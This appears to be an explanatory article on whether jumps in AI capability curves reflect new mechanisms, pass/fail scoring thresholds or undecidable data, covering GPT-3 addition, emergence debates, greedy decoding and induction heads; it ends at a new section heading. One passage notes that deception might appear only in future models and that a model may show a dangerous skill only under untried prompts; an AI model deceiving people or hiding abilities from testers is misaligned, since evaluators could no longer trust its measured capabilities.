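# How to test whether an apparent jump in an AI capability is a new mechanism, a threshold effect or undecidable from the data

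## What a capability breakpoint is, and the explanations that compete

A capability breakpoint is a point on a scale axis where an AI model's measured ability appears to change level or slope abruptly. The scale can be the number of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), the amount of training computation or data, the number of training steps or, in some studies, the release date. Researchers have reported breakpoints in language models for arithmetic, translation, multi-step reasoning and many other tasks, but they still disagree about the causes.

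Three-digit addition is the standard example of a capability breakpoint. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a set of eight language models that differ mainly in size. The researchers gave every model the same 2,000 problems, such as "What is 556 plus 497?", with fifty solved examples before each one (a "few-shot" prompt). They counted an answer as correct only if it was exactly right.

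| Parameters | Correct | Correct out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 3 |
| 350 million | 0.45% | 9 |
| 760 million | 0.30% | 6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 11 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 15 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 18 |
| 13 billion | 8.40% | 168 |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 1,608 |

Six successively larger models, spanning a fiftyfold range of size, get almost nothing right, and then the score rises sharply. Memorisation explains very little of this. The researchers found only 17 of the 2,000 problems in the training text, and the wrong answers often contained mistakes such as a forgotten carry.

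The breakpoint is harder to locate than it looks, because its position depends on how gains are measured. In percentage points, the largest gain comes between 13 and 175 billion parameters, which is the step the GPT-3 researchers remarked on. In ratios, the steepest gain comes earlier. From 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, the model doubles in size and the number of correct answers grows ninefold. The last step takes a thirteenfold increase in size to produce a similar multiple, though the ceiling of 2,000 correct answers would have capped that multiple at twelve. The location also depends on the task. The 13-billion model already got about half of the two-digit sums right, while even the largest model got only about 9% of the five-digit sums right.

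### The 2022 definition

Two years later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave curves like this one their usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and wrote that nobody could therefore have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They took the general idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives essentially the same definition.

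Their plots show task score against training compute, with one dot per model. Across eight tasks and five model families, scores stay close to random guessing up to some scale, then rise well above it. On a test that mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 rose above near-random scores at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA, a Google model, at 68 billion. DeepMind's Gopher beat chance on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, only at 280 billion.

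One of their examples shows how a flat stretch can mislead. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 model performed at chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change those developers had proposed.

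The definition omits that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, as Wei and colleagues noted themselves. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where a 137-billion LaMDA and the 175-billion GPT-3 did not, possibly because it had better training data. The scale for addition also seems to have changed. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 100% on simple addition for Llama 3 8B, a Meta model smaller than the GPT-3 that scored 8.4%, though the two tests differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, a breakpoint clearly belongs to a particular family of models under a particular test, and "addition emerges at 13 billion parameters" is shorthand for a much narrower claim.

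### From logits to a score

To see how a jump can arise, it helps to follow one answer from the network to the score sheet. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short chunks: a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. At each position the network computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

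p(token) = exp(*z* of that token) / sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens

Greedy decoding, also called argmax, always outputs the token with the highest probability, adds it to the text and repeats. It is correct when the margin, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor, is positive. If only two tokens are plausible, a margin of −0.1 gives the correct one a probability of 47.5%, and +0.1 gives it 52.5%. A very small change in the network therefore switches the output from wrong to right.

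Exact match scores an answer 1 if all of it equals the reference and 0 otherwise. A continuous metric can show partial progress. The usual choice is the log-probability of the correct answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its successive tokens. It can rise for a long time while greedy decoding still produces the wrong answer.

The latent score is the continuous quantity behind a pass/fail result. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, relates the two as A = P(Z > τ), where A is the reported ability at some scale, Z is the latent score and τ is the pass mark. If Z rises slowly and most of its values lie close together, A can jump from near 0 to near 1 as those values pass τ.

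The observation rule is everything that turns the latent score into the reported number: the prompt, the decoding, the method of extracting an answer from the reply, and the scoring. Two teams can both report "accuracy on addition" under different rules. The GPT-3 team used fifty solved examples and required an exact answer. *Tokenization counts* (2024), a study of addition in later GPT models, presented one to eight solved examples as earlier chat turns, used greedy decoding, and extracted the number from whatever the model wrote. A reply of "The sum is 1053" passes under that rule but fails under one that compares the entire reply with "1053".

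A training run typically starts from random parameter values and takes its data in a random order. The seed is the number that fixes those random choices. The same recipe with another seed gives a different model of the same size. The GPT-3 table has one model per size, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between seeds.

### What could produce the jump

Training may have given the larger model a new mechanism that the smaller ones lack entirely, such as a working internal routine for carrying digits, and this mechanism would explain the jump in score. Wei and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that size might matter because a task with a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with at least roughly that many layers. It is easy to propose a new mechanism for any curve, so Zhao asks for interventions. Disabling the supposed mechanism should remove the ability,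 and copying it into a model that lacks it should restore the ability.

Another explanation is that nothing new appears, and a smoothly rising latent score crosses a fixed pass mark. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford made this case in 2023. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates it with the sum 100 plus 278, for which 376 is a much better answer than −9.34, though both score zero under exact match. Wei and colleagues had already seen signs of this on six tasks, where the log-probability of the right answer improved among small models that scored near the floor. But they thought the explanation was incomplete at best, because scores also jump on classification tasks, which don't require the model to get a long answer entirely right.

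A curve can also jump while the underlying skill stays the same, if the prompt, the answer format or the scoring changes between one point and the next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 34.2% on three-digit addition with no solved examples in the prompt, 65.5% with one and 80.4% with fifty, without any change to its parameters. This is an obvious risk when the horizontal axis is the release date and each developer tests its own models.

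In a subtler version, the test stays the same but larger models may respond differently to the same prompt, for instance by answering in the required format where a smaller model rambles or declines to answer. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Snell and colleagues that offers some support for this: fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can unlock abilities that smaller models already had but that ordinary testing did not reveal.

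Random variation between training runs could also explain a jump. If a training recipe produces the ability with only some random seeds, a curve with one run per model size can jump just because of the seeds used.

The data may not be enough to decide between these explanations. GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a steady climb and a sudden jump at 100 billion would fit its eight data points equally well. It is also impossible to tell from exact-match scores alone whether the latent score was smooth. A fair test of such a curve must therefore allow "undecided" as a result.

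### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Several of these explanations can be true of the same jump, though writers often treat them as rivals. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a public suite of language models with saved copies from throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and ten seeds per size. In one task, where the model had to continue a repeated sequence of digits, the probability of the correct digit stayed very small and then leapt between one saved copy and the next. The leap coincided with a change in attention patterns, the weights that determine which earlier tokens the network draws on at each position. When the researchers inserted the later patterns into the earlier copy, they recovered most of the performance.

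So the jump had a mechanism, but chance also played a part, since it came at different times for different seeds and never came in some of the smaller models. Larger models made the jump earlier on average.

A flat line followed by a leap on a plot of plain probability could still hide steady progress in log-probability, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is invisible on such a plot. Baherwani and colleagues have better evidence of an abrupt change, from an artificial task they built to have a known correct attention pattern. The training loss, which is the negative log-probability, also fell in sharp steps as attention heads learned parts of that pattern.

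It is therefore useful to ask separately whether the latent score is broken, meaning that it changes level or slope at some scale, and whether there is a new mechanism. Either, both or neither can be true.

A mechanism can grow gradually and still produce a sudden jump in score. The clearest case is grokking, in which a small network fits its training examples early but only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. In networks that learn modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), researchers could track the parts of the eventual mechanism as they formed, well before the visible jump. Zhao describes the jump as a delayed readout of a slow internal change. Conversely, the latent score can break without a new mechanism. If a developer adds a large amount of arithmetic text to the training data for its biggest model only, the score may break at that size even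 though the model is only more reliable at what the smaller models already did.

Some researchers would drop abruptness from the definition of emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that emergence in physics requires a new and simpler description of a system, as when fluid dynamics replaces the tracking of individual molecules, but does not require a sudden change. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, adopt the same standard and conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They add that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against this standard.

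That is a demanding standard, and a forecaster can care about a sudden jump whether or not it deserves the word "emergence". But the criticism shows that even a steep benchmark curve cannot establish whether a model has a new mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reports sharp transitions in continuous metrics as well as in pass/fail scores. It still lists the question of which changes in behaviour reflect real internal changes as an open problem.

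### What hangs on the answer

Developers train small models partly to forecast how large ones will perform. This works well for average performance. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) contrasts smooth general improvement with jumps in specific skills, and compares the first to seasonal averages and the second to daily weather.

How to forecast a specific skill depends on what causes the jump. If the latent score is smooth and the pass mark is fixed, a developer can measure log-probabilities in small models and estimate the size at which models will start to answer correctly. If the latent score itself breaks, there is no smooth trend to extrapolate, though measurements of a slowly forming mechanism might give some warning. If the pass mark moved, the small models may already have had the skill, and the developer needs better tests. If chance determines whether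 a model acquires the skill, the forecast has to be a probability, and one trained model of each size is too few to estimate it.

The same reasoning applies to unwanted abilities. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* calls abrupt jumps a significant challenge for safety assurance, and Wei and colleagues list inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the risks that might appear only in future models. If a developer tests its current model for a dangerous skill and the score is zero, the skill may be one doubling of scale away or many, or the model may already have it but show it only under a prompt that the testers did not try.

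## How pass/fail scoring can turn smooth progress into a jump

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares the threshold explanation to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete gradually jumps higher with training, but the share of attempts that clear the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly.

A language model faces a hurdle of this kind in two places, exact match and greedy decoding, and the mathematics differs between them.

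### Every token has to be right

Suppose a model samples an answer of L tokens, and each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all L tokens are correct is then p^L.

| Accuracy per token (p) | 1-token answer | 5-token answer | 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 36% |
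| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

When a model's per-token accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, its score on 20-token answers reaches only 12%. Going from 90% to 99% then adds 70 points. Small tests exaggerate the jump. At 80% per-token accuracy, a model gets about 1.2% of 20-token answers right, so it would more often than not score zero on a 50-question test.

Taking the logarithm of the exact-match score undoes this effect, since log(accuracy) = L × log(p), which rises smoothly if p does. A quick check on the GPT-3 addition results is to treat each answer as three independent digits and take the cube root of each score, which gives the implied accuracy per digit. This rises from 11% at 125 million parameters to 21% at 6.7 billion, a gain of about ten points over a fiftyfold increase in size. It then more than doubles to 44% when the size roughly doubles to 13 billion, and reaches 93% at 175 billion.

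Setting L to three is crude, because many of the sums have four digits and a token can hold several digits. But a different L would only rescale all the logarithms by the same factor, so the break between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters would remain. If the errors are independent, the length of the answer cannot explain this jump by itself, and the accuracy per token must also jump.

### Greedy decoding makes a near-tie all or nothing

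Greedy decoding can turn smooth progress into a jump because its output switches from wrong to right when the margin, the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer, rises above zero. Accuracy under greedy decoding is therefore the share of items with a positive margin.

To see how fast that share can change, let the margins on a set of one-token items follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let μ rise by 0.5 logits for every tenfold increase in compute. Then

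greedy accuracy = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table compares a test whose items are nearly alike (σ = 0.1) with a more varied one (σ = 1). The column for probability applies to an item with the mean margin and two plausible answers.

| Compute, relative to the crossing point | Mean margin | Probability of the correct answer | Greedy accuracy, σ = 0.1 | Greedy accuracy, σ = 1 |
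|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.2 | 45% | 2% | 42% |
| 0.63 | −0.1 | 47.5% | 16% | 46% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.6 | +0.1 | 52.5% | 84% | 54% |
| 2.5 | +0.2 | 55% | 98% | 58% |

When items are nearly identical, accuracy rises from about 2% to 98% as compute grows about sixfold, or 0.8 of a tenfold step, while the probability of the correct answer rises by only ten percentage points. When σ = 1, the same rise in accuracy requires the mean margin to go from −2 to +2, which takes eight tenfold steps. In general, the rise spans four standard deviations, so it takes 4σ/b tenfold steps, where b is the gain in margin per step.

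The model improves at the same rate in both columns. For a given rate of improvement, the curve is sharper when the items are more alike.

Greedy decoding produces an answer of several tokens only if each token is the most probable one at its position. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Yao, 2026) describes this as a chain of local decisions in which a single weak step can ruin the whole answer. The paper studies diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens in any order, but the arithmetic applies to ordinary models too. A four-token answer with a probability of 80% at each step has a total probability of about 41%, and so does one with three steps at 99% and one at 42%. Greedy decoding always produces the first answer, because no other token can have a probability above 20% at any step. It misses the second if another token has a probability above 42% at the weak step.

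So p^L is the wrong formula for greedy decoding if p is the probability of a token. Log-probability, the usual continuous metric, doesn't determine the exact-match score, because two models can have the same total log-probability but differ in their weakest step.

### Rounding noise near a tie

If tiny differences in margin decide the output, numerical rounding should be able to change it, and measurements confirm that it can. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in two common 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. Across six models and three benchmarks, 49% to 100% of greedy outputs differed between the two formats. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model given 100 maths problems, 59 outputs diverged, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied at the point of divergence. The median margin at that point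 was about 0.00001 logits, compared with 5.9 in matched outputs that agreed.

Most such flips only change the wording, but some change the answer. Du and colleagues found that one 3-billion-parameter model's answers switched between right and wrong on 19% of the maths problems. The overall score can stay about the same because answers switch in both directions.

Outputs can change even when the number format stays fixed. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) compared different ways of running one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, that are equivalent in exact arithmetic. Padding the prompt to a standard length changed 68% of 150 outputs, and processing four prompts together changed 69%. Repeating the original procedure changed none of 60. The changed outputs always first diverged at a position where the top two logits were at most 0.375 apart, and only 11% of positions were that close.

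The whole rise in the worked example, from a mean margin of −0.2 to +0.2, fits inside that range, but rounding would tend to blur the rise. If rounding adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each margin, the effective spread grows from 0.1 to 0.14, and the climb from 2% to 98% takes 1.1 tenfold steps instead of 0.8. The danger is greater when different software runs each model on the curve. Khan and Kumar R cite a comparison in which changing only the inference engine moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points, enough to create or hide a modest jump.

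These measurements also raise a doubt about the argmax effect. Across all positions, the median gap between the top two tokens was 3.12 logits. This suggests that margins usually differ between questions by a logit or more, although the gap isn't quite the same measure as the margin of a correct answer. For the argmax effect to produce a jump, the test would have to be extraordinarily uniform, with a spread of about 0.1, or the margin would have to rise much faster than half a logit per step. A mixed set of exam questions probably isn't that uniform, though sums generated from a template might be.

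If uniform items cause jumps, jumps should be most common in arithmetic. Wei and colleagues classified 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, and were surprised that a relatively low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks showed an abrupt rise. This is weak evidence against this explanation, because most of the keywords they used covered fewer than twenty tasks and nobody measured how alike the items were.

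### Scoring the same outputs twice

The best evidence for the threshold explanation comes from scoring the same answers in two ways. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo collected answers from the GPT-3 family on two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. They scored the answers by exact match and again by token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. For an answer of L tokens, each independently correct with probability p, the expected distance is about L × (1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises.

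Performance on answers of four or five digits jumped when scored by exact match, but the same outputs showed gradual improvement when scored by token edit distance. The researchers then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts. So at least on these tasks, the small models had some ability, but the original tests were too small to detect it.

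The evidence for smoothness is weaker, because OpenAI offered public access to only four model sizes at the time: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. These did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, where the implied accuracy per digit breaks in the original addition results. The two largest sizes differ by a factor of 26, so the four points cannot rule out a break between those two sizes.

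Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed published results on BIG-Bench. They measured abruptness by dividing the total change in a score across model sizes by the typical change between neighbouring sizes. Possible jumps appeared under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a separate list of abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, jumps appeared under four metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

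The 92% would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, because a widely used metric will account for many jumps simply because it is widely used. The researchers can partly answer this objection, since the benchmark often scores a task in several ways and the jumps did not appear under the other metrics. They also tested the LaMDA models directly. On tasks where multiple-choice grade jumped, they switched to the Brier score and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives the correct option.

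They also argue that a few performance curves will look abrupt by chance because there are so many of them. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations.

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new "ability" as the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, and this share rose abruptly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly on single images, but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when they had to classify several images in a row correctly to score.

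These experiments show that a pass mark can turn smooth progress into a jump, but they can't establish that this caused the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that language models may still have emergent abilities and that their claim covers only some of the reported cases.

### Longer answers delay the jump

A good explanation of a jump should also predict where it will occur. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) derives such a prediction for an answer with k separate fields, each correct with probability s, independently of the others. A graded score, the average share of correct fields, equals s. Exact match equals s^k, which is the p^L formula with fields in place of tokens.

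They then let the error shrink as a power of scale, so that 1 − s is at most a × λ^(−α), where λ is the scale and a and α are positive constants. A single field is certain to reach a pass mark τ by the scale

λ = (a / (1 − τ))^(1/α)

and a k-field answer is certain to reach it by a scale k^(1/α) times larger. Take a = 1, α = 1 and a pass mark of 90%. One field reaches 90% at scale 10, where its accuracy has risen by only about one percentage point since scale 9. Two fields together reach 90% at scale 20. If the error shrinks more slowly, with α = 0.5, the delay for two fields is fourfold. The proof gives a scale by which the score must have crossed, so the actual crossing can come somewhat earlier.

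Longer answers make the curve steeper when the horizontal axis is s, but on the usual logarithmic axis of model size, they mostly move it to the right. In Schaeffer and colleagues' version, the loss per token is a power of model size N, and exact-match accuracy is exp(−L × (N/c)^(−α)), with c a constant and α positive. Multiplying L by four has the same effect as multiplying c by 4^(1/α), which shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape. With α = 1, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% over a 22-fold increase in model size, whether the answer has five tokens or five hundred.

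Researchers can test this by giving the same models versions of one task that differ only in the length of the answer, k. If the threshold explanation is right, the crossing points should scale as k^(1/α), with the same α throughout. GPT-3's scores on sums fell as digits were added, which is consistent with this explanation. But longer sums also involve more carrying, so each digit may be harder to get right.

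Alpay and Alakkad tested nine trained models for the effect with 23 questions. Six questions gave a formula for s and a pass mark, and the models had to find the smallest whole-number scale at which s reaches the mark and the size of the last increase. Under exact scoring, an answer counted as correct only if both numbers were right. Eight models got none of the six right, and Qwen3 14B got all six.

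The graded score also jumped between neighbouring models. The eight weaker models scored 0, 0.5 or 1 out of a possible 6, and Qwen3 14B scored 6. These results don't support Alpay and Alakkad's interpretation of the pass/fail jump as a scoring artefact, which relies on the graded score having risen gradually through the panel. The models also come from different families and are ranked by their results on the test itself, so there is no scale axis on which to look for a smooth trend. Alpay and Alakkad call the probe deliberately small and say it is not evidence for their theorems, which rest on proofs.

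### Objections to the smoother scores

Critics of the mirage argument doubt that token edit distance measures anything useful. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants only 38. Partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and would not help to test whether the model can add. Edit distance also doesn't track how close a wrong number is to the correct one. If the correct sum is 400 and each digit is a token, 399 has three errors and 900 has only one.

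This is a fair objection to edit distance as a measure of ability. To test the threshold explanation, however, researchers use it to check whether accuracy per token was already improving while exact match stayed flat, and a wrong sum with three correct digits is informative for that purpose. A sceptic can still object that the researchers chose the metric after seeing the jump. The log-probability of the correct answer is harder to dismiss, because it gives no credit to wrong answers and was already the standard training measure.

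Wei's harder test for any smooth metric is whether it can predict a larger model's exact-match score from smaller models. He wrote in 2023 that he had seen no substantial evidence that one could, and that his own team's log-probability curves had not allowed such predictions. A jump may be hard to forecast even when it is proven to be a scoring artefact. Windows on Theory argues that many real tasks require a long chain of steps to go right, and that people often can't list those steps before they have solved the task. Without that list, nobody can measure the success probability p of each step and multiply the results.

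Another objection is that jumps also appear when the scoring allows partial credit. Wei and colleagues re-scored three text-generation tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which score a model's text by comparing it with a reference. Performance still jumped on all three tasks, whichever metric they used. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE are sharp metrics too. In their simulations, a small increase in errors per token made both scores fall steeply. BLEU multiplies together the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so an answer with no matching run of four scores zero. The three-word answer "hello there general" therefore scores zero even against an identical reference. Their reply weakens the objection but does not cover BLEURT.

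Log-probability does not always change smoothly with scale. Wei and colleagues found an "elbow" in the loss of three generation tasks at the scale where exact match began to rise sharply. Wei describes the elbow for transliteration into phonetic symbols as a large kink that would have been hard to predict. On some tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. A fixed pass mark cannot produce that pattern from a latent score that only goes up, so the latent score would have to fall and then recover. Berti and colleagues reviewed the dispute and concluded that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

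On multiple-choice tasks, a model can give the correct option a higher log-probability without increasing its margin over the incorrect ones. Wei and colleagues found that on three such tasks, the loss fell with scale for both correct and incorrect options. They attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities, which made very low values rarer for every option. The Brier score can similarly improve when a model becomes less confident in its wrong answers, even if it doesn't choose the right ones more often. The smooth curves for LaMDA therefore don't show whether its margins also changed smoothly.

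In the same three tasks, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options began to separate only at a certain scale, and accuracy rose substantially as they did. One of the tasks has 32 questions, so its curve is noisy. The gap between the options' log-probabilities determines which one the model picks. If that gap stays flat and then starts to widen, the latent score itself has changed slope, and the pass mark did not create the break.

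## The case for a new mechanism

A break in the latent score, like the one in Wei's multiple-choice tasks, could still come from an existing computation that became more reliable. Showing that a new mechanism caused the break requires identifying a computation inside the network that is absent before the break and present after it, and whose removal eliminates the gain.

The removal test rules out computations that are present but don't contribute to the ability. Researchers often search a network with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the network's internal activity. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, points out that a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. Ablation, or switching a component off, can test whether it does. The test needs a control, because deleting a whole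 layer would destroy addition along with almost everything else. Removing the supposed mechanism should damage the ability much more than removing other parts of similar size.

A curve of scores cannot meet this standard, because different internal changes can produce the same curve. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) gives an example with two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. A network using the expected mechanism would first work out who the director is. In one training set-up, the curve had the usual shape of grokking, with a sudden late rise in accuracy on new questions. But the network did not get its answers by working out the intermediate step in its middle layers, and what it had learned transferred less well than in networks that did. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) makes the more general point that learning a useful feature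 and reaching high test accuracy are separate events, and that the delay between them can have different causes even when the curves look similar.

### How an induction head works

One of the best-documented candidates for a new mechanism is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. An attention head is a component that, at each position, draws information from selected earlier tokens. Each layer of a network contains one or more of them. Suppose a story mentions "Ada Brook" and later reaches "Ada" again. Two heads in different layers together predict "Brook":

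1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Brook" now carries a record that "Ada" came just before.
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head in a later layer attends to positions whose record matches the current token. This leads it to "Brook".
3. The induction head raises the logit of "Brook", which makes it more likely to come next.

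The process takes two layers because "Brook" and the second "Ada" initially share no information that a head could match, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025).

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues therefore identify induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by giving the network a random sequence of tokens and then repeating it. Memorised phrases don't help predict random text, so a head that attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's logit must be using the repetition.

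### The abrupt change during training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 language models, with copies saved throughout training. They measured how much each model benefits from context by subtracting its average loss on the 500th token of a text from its average loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) early in training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means a model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

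Induction heads formed during the same period of training as the jump. The measure has no pass/fail threshold, so the jump cannot be an artefact of exact-match scoring or greedy decoding. No scheduled change in the learning rate or other training settings coincided with this period.

Individual predictions also changed as one would expect from induction. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" where the name had already appeared. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". A general improvement in language skill would not explain why they got worse there.

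Several experiments suggest that the heads cause the improvement:

- **One-layer models.** These models cannot form ordinary induction heads, and they never gained much from context.
- **A changed architecture.** The researchers let each head match on a mixture of the current token and the one before it, which does the job of the previous-token head. One-layer models then showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier than before.
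- **Ablation.** In small models built only from attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all the benefit of context.

For small attention-only models, this evidence meets all three parts of the criterion, but it is weaker for large models. The researchers trained each model only once. For their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, they had no ablations and only about 15 saved copies of each model to date the change from. They also suggest a rival explanation, that models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general and that induction heads are only one of several results. Ablation in small models can't rule that out for large ones, which have many more heads to combine.

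Muşat and colleagues studied how an induction head forms in a simplified two-layer network trained on an artificial labelling task. They proved that training can change only 19 independent quantities in this network, and found that only three became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final query attend to the matching label, and the third makes the network output that label. The loss fell as these three grew. When they fixed the other 16 at zero, the head formed slightly sooner.

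They also proved that the three quantities always emerge in the same order, and that the time this takes grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long. Because the order is fixed, researchers may be able to forecast an induction head from its precursor. But the three quantities start at zero and grow continuously, so a researcher has to decide how large they must be before the mechanism counts as present rather than absent.

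Induction heads explain an abrupt change during training. They don't explain a jump between two large models of different sizes, because every model with at least two layers formed them and got about the same benefit from context by the end of training. The jump in GPT-3's addition scores between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters would need some other mechanism.

### Ability plotted against training loss

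In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues studied much larger models and argued that jumps can remain when the metric changes. They plotted ability against pre-training loss, which is a model's average loss on its training text. They considered loss a better measure of learning than size because a small model with a lot of training can match a large one with little.

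*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compares models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Copies saved during training were tested on twelve benchmarks. Models of different sizes performed about equally well when they had the same loss. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. Those four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

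On the two exams, the researchers checked whether the tipping point came from pass/fail scoring. It remained when they plotted the probability of the correct option. It also remained under the Brier score, though this takes some explanation, because the Brier score had been improving before the tipping point too. For a question with four options, they added up the squared errors in the four probabilities. A model that gives every option 25% scores

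(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.75

and lower is better. Before the tipping point, the models were no better than 0.75, so the early improvement only brought them closer to an even guess. The smooth Brier curves for LaMDA could hide a break in the same way.

Du and colleagues proposed a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They wrote performance above chance as f(L) when the loss L is below a threshold η, and as zero otherwise. With a fixed amount of training data, loss falls with model size N roughly as

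L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the lowest loss that any size can reach, and N₀ and α are constants. The ability should then appear at

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

so a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. The formula describes where the break falls without explaining why there is one.

The evidence for the tipping point is fairly narrow. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models, but none scored clearly above chance on the four benchmarks, so the rise appears only in the three larger training runs. They did not use continuous metrics on the maths problems, and the value of 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Still, the answer format probably didn't cause the delayed rise, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start. The researchers suspected instead that the four benchmarks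 were harder.

Later work mostly supports using loss to predict when an ability will appear. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trained small models of several sizes to recall and continue number sequences. Larger models acquired these skills after fewer training examples, but all sizes acquired a given skill at about the same loss. That loss was near 0.065 for one skill and slightly above 0.1 for another, so the shared threshold of 2.2 may not be typical.

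Reviewers interpret the 2024 result differently. Berti and colleagues emphasise that loss predicts performance largely independently of model size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) presents the loss threshold as an alternative to definitions based on scale, and discusses it alongside explanations based on learning from context. Kendiukhov reads the result as support for treating emergent abilities as phase transitions during training. That reading goes further than the 2024 experiments do. They are good evidence of a break in a continuous metric, but they involved no analysis of the models' internals and do not identify a mechanism.

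### Testing grokking as a phase transition

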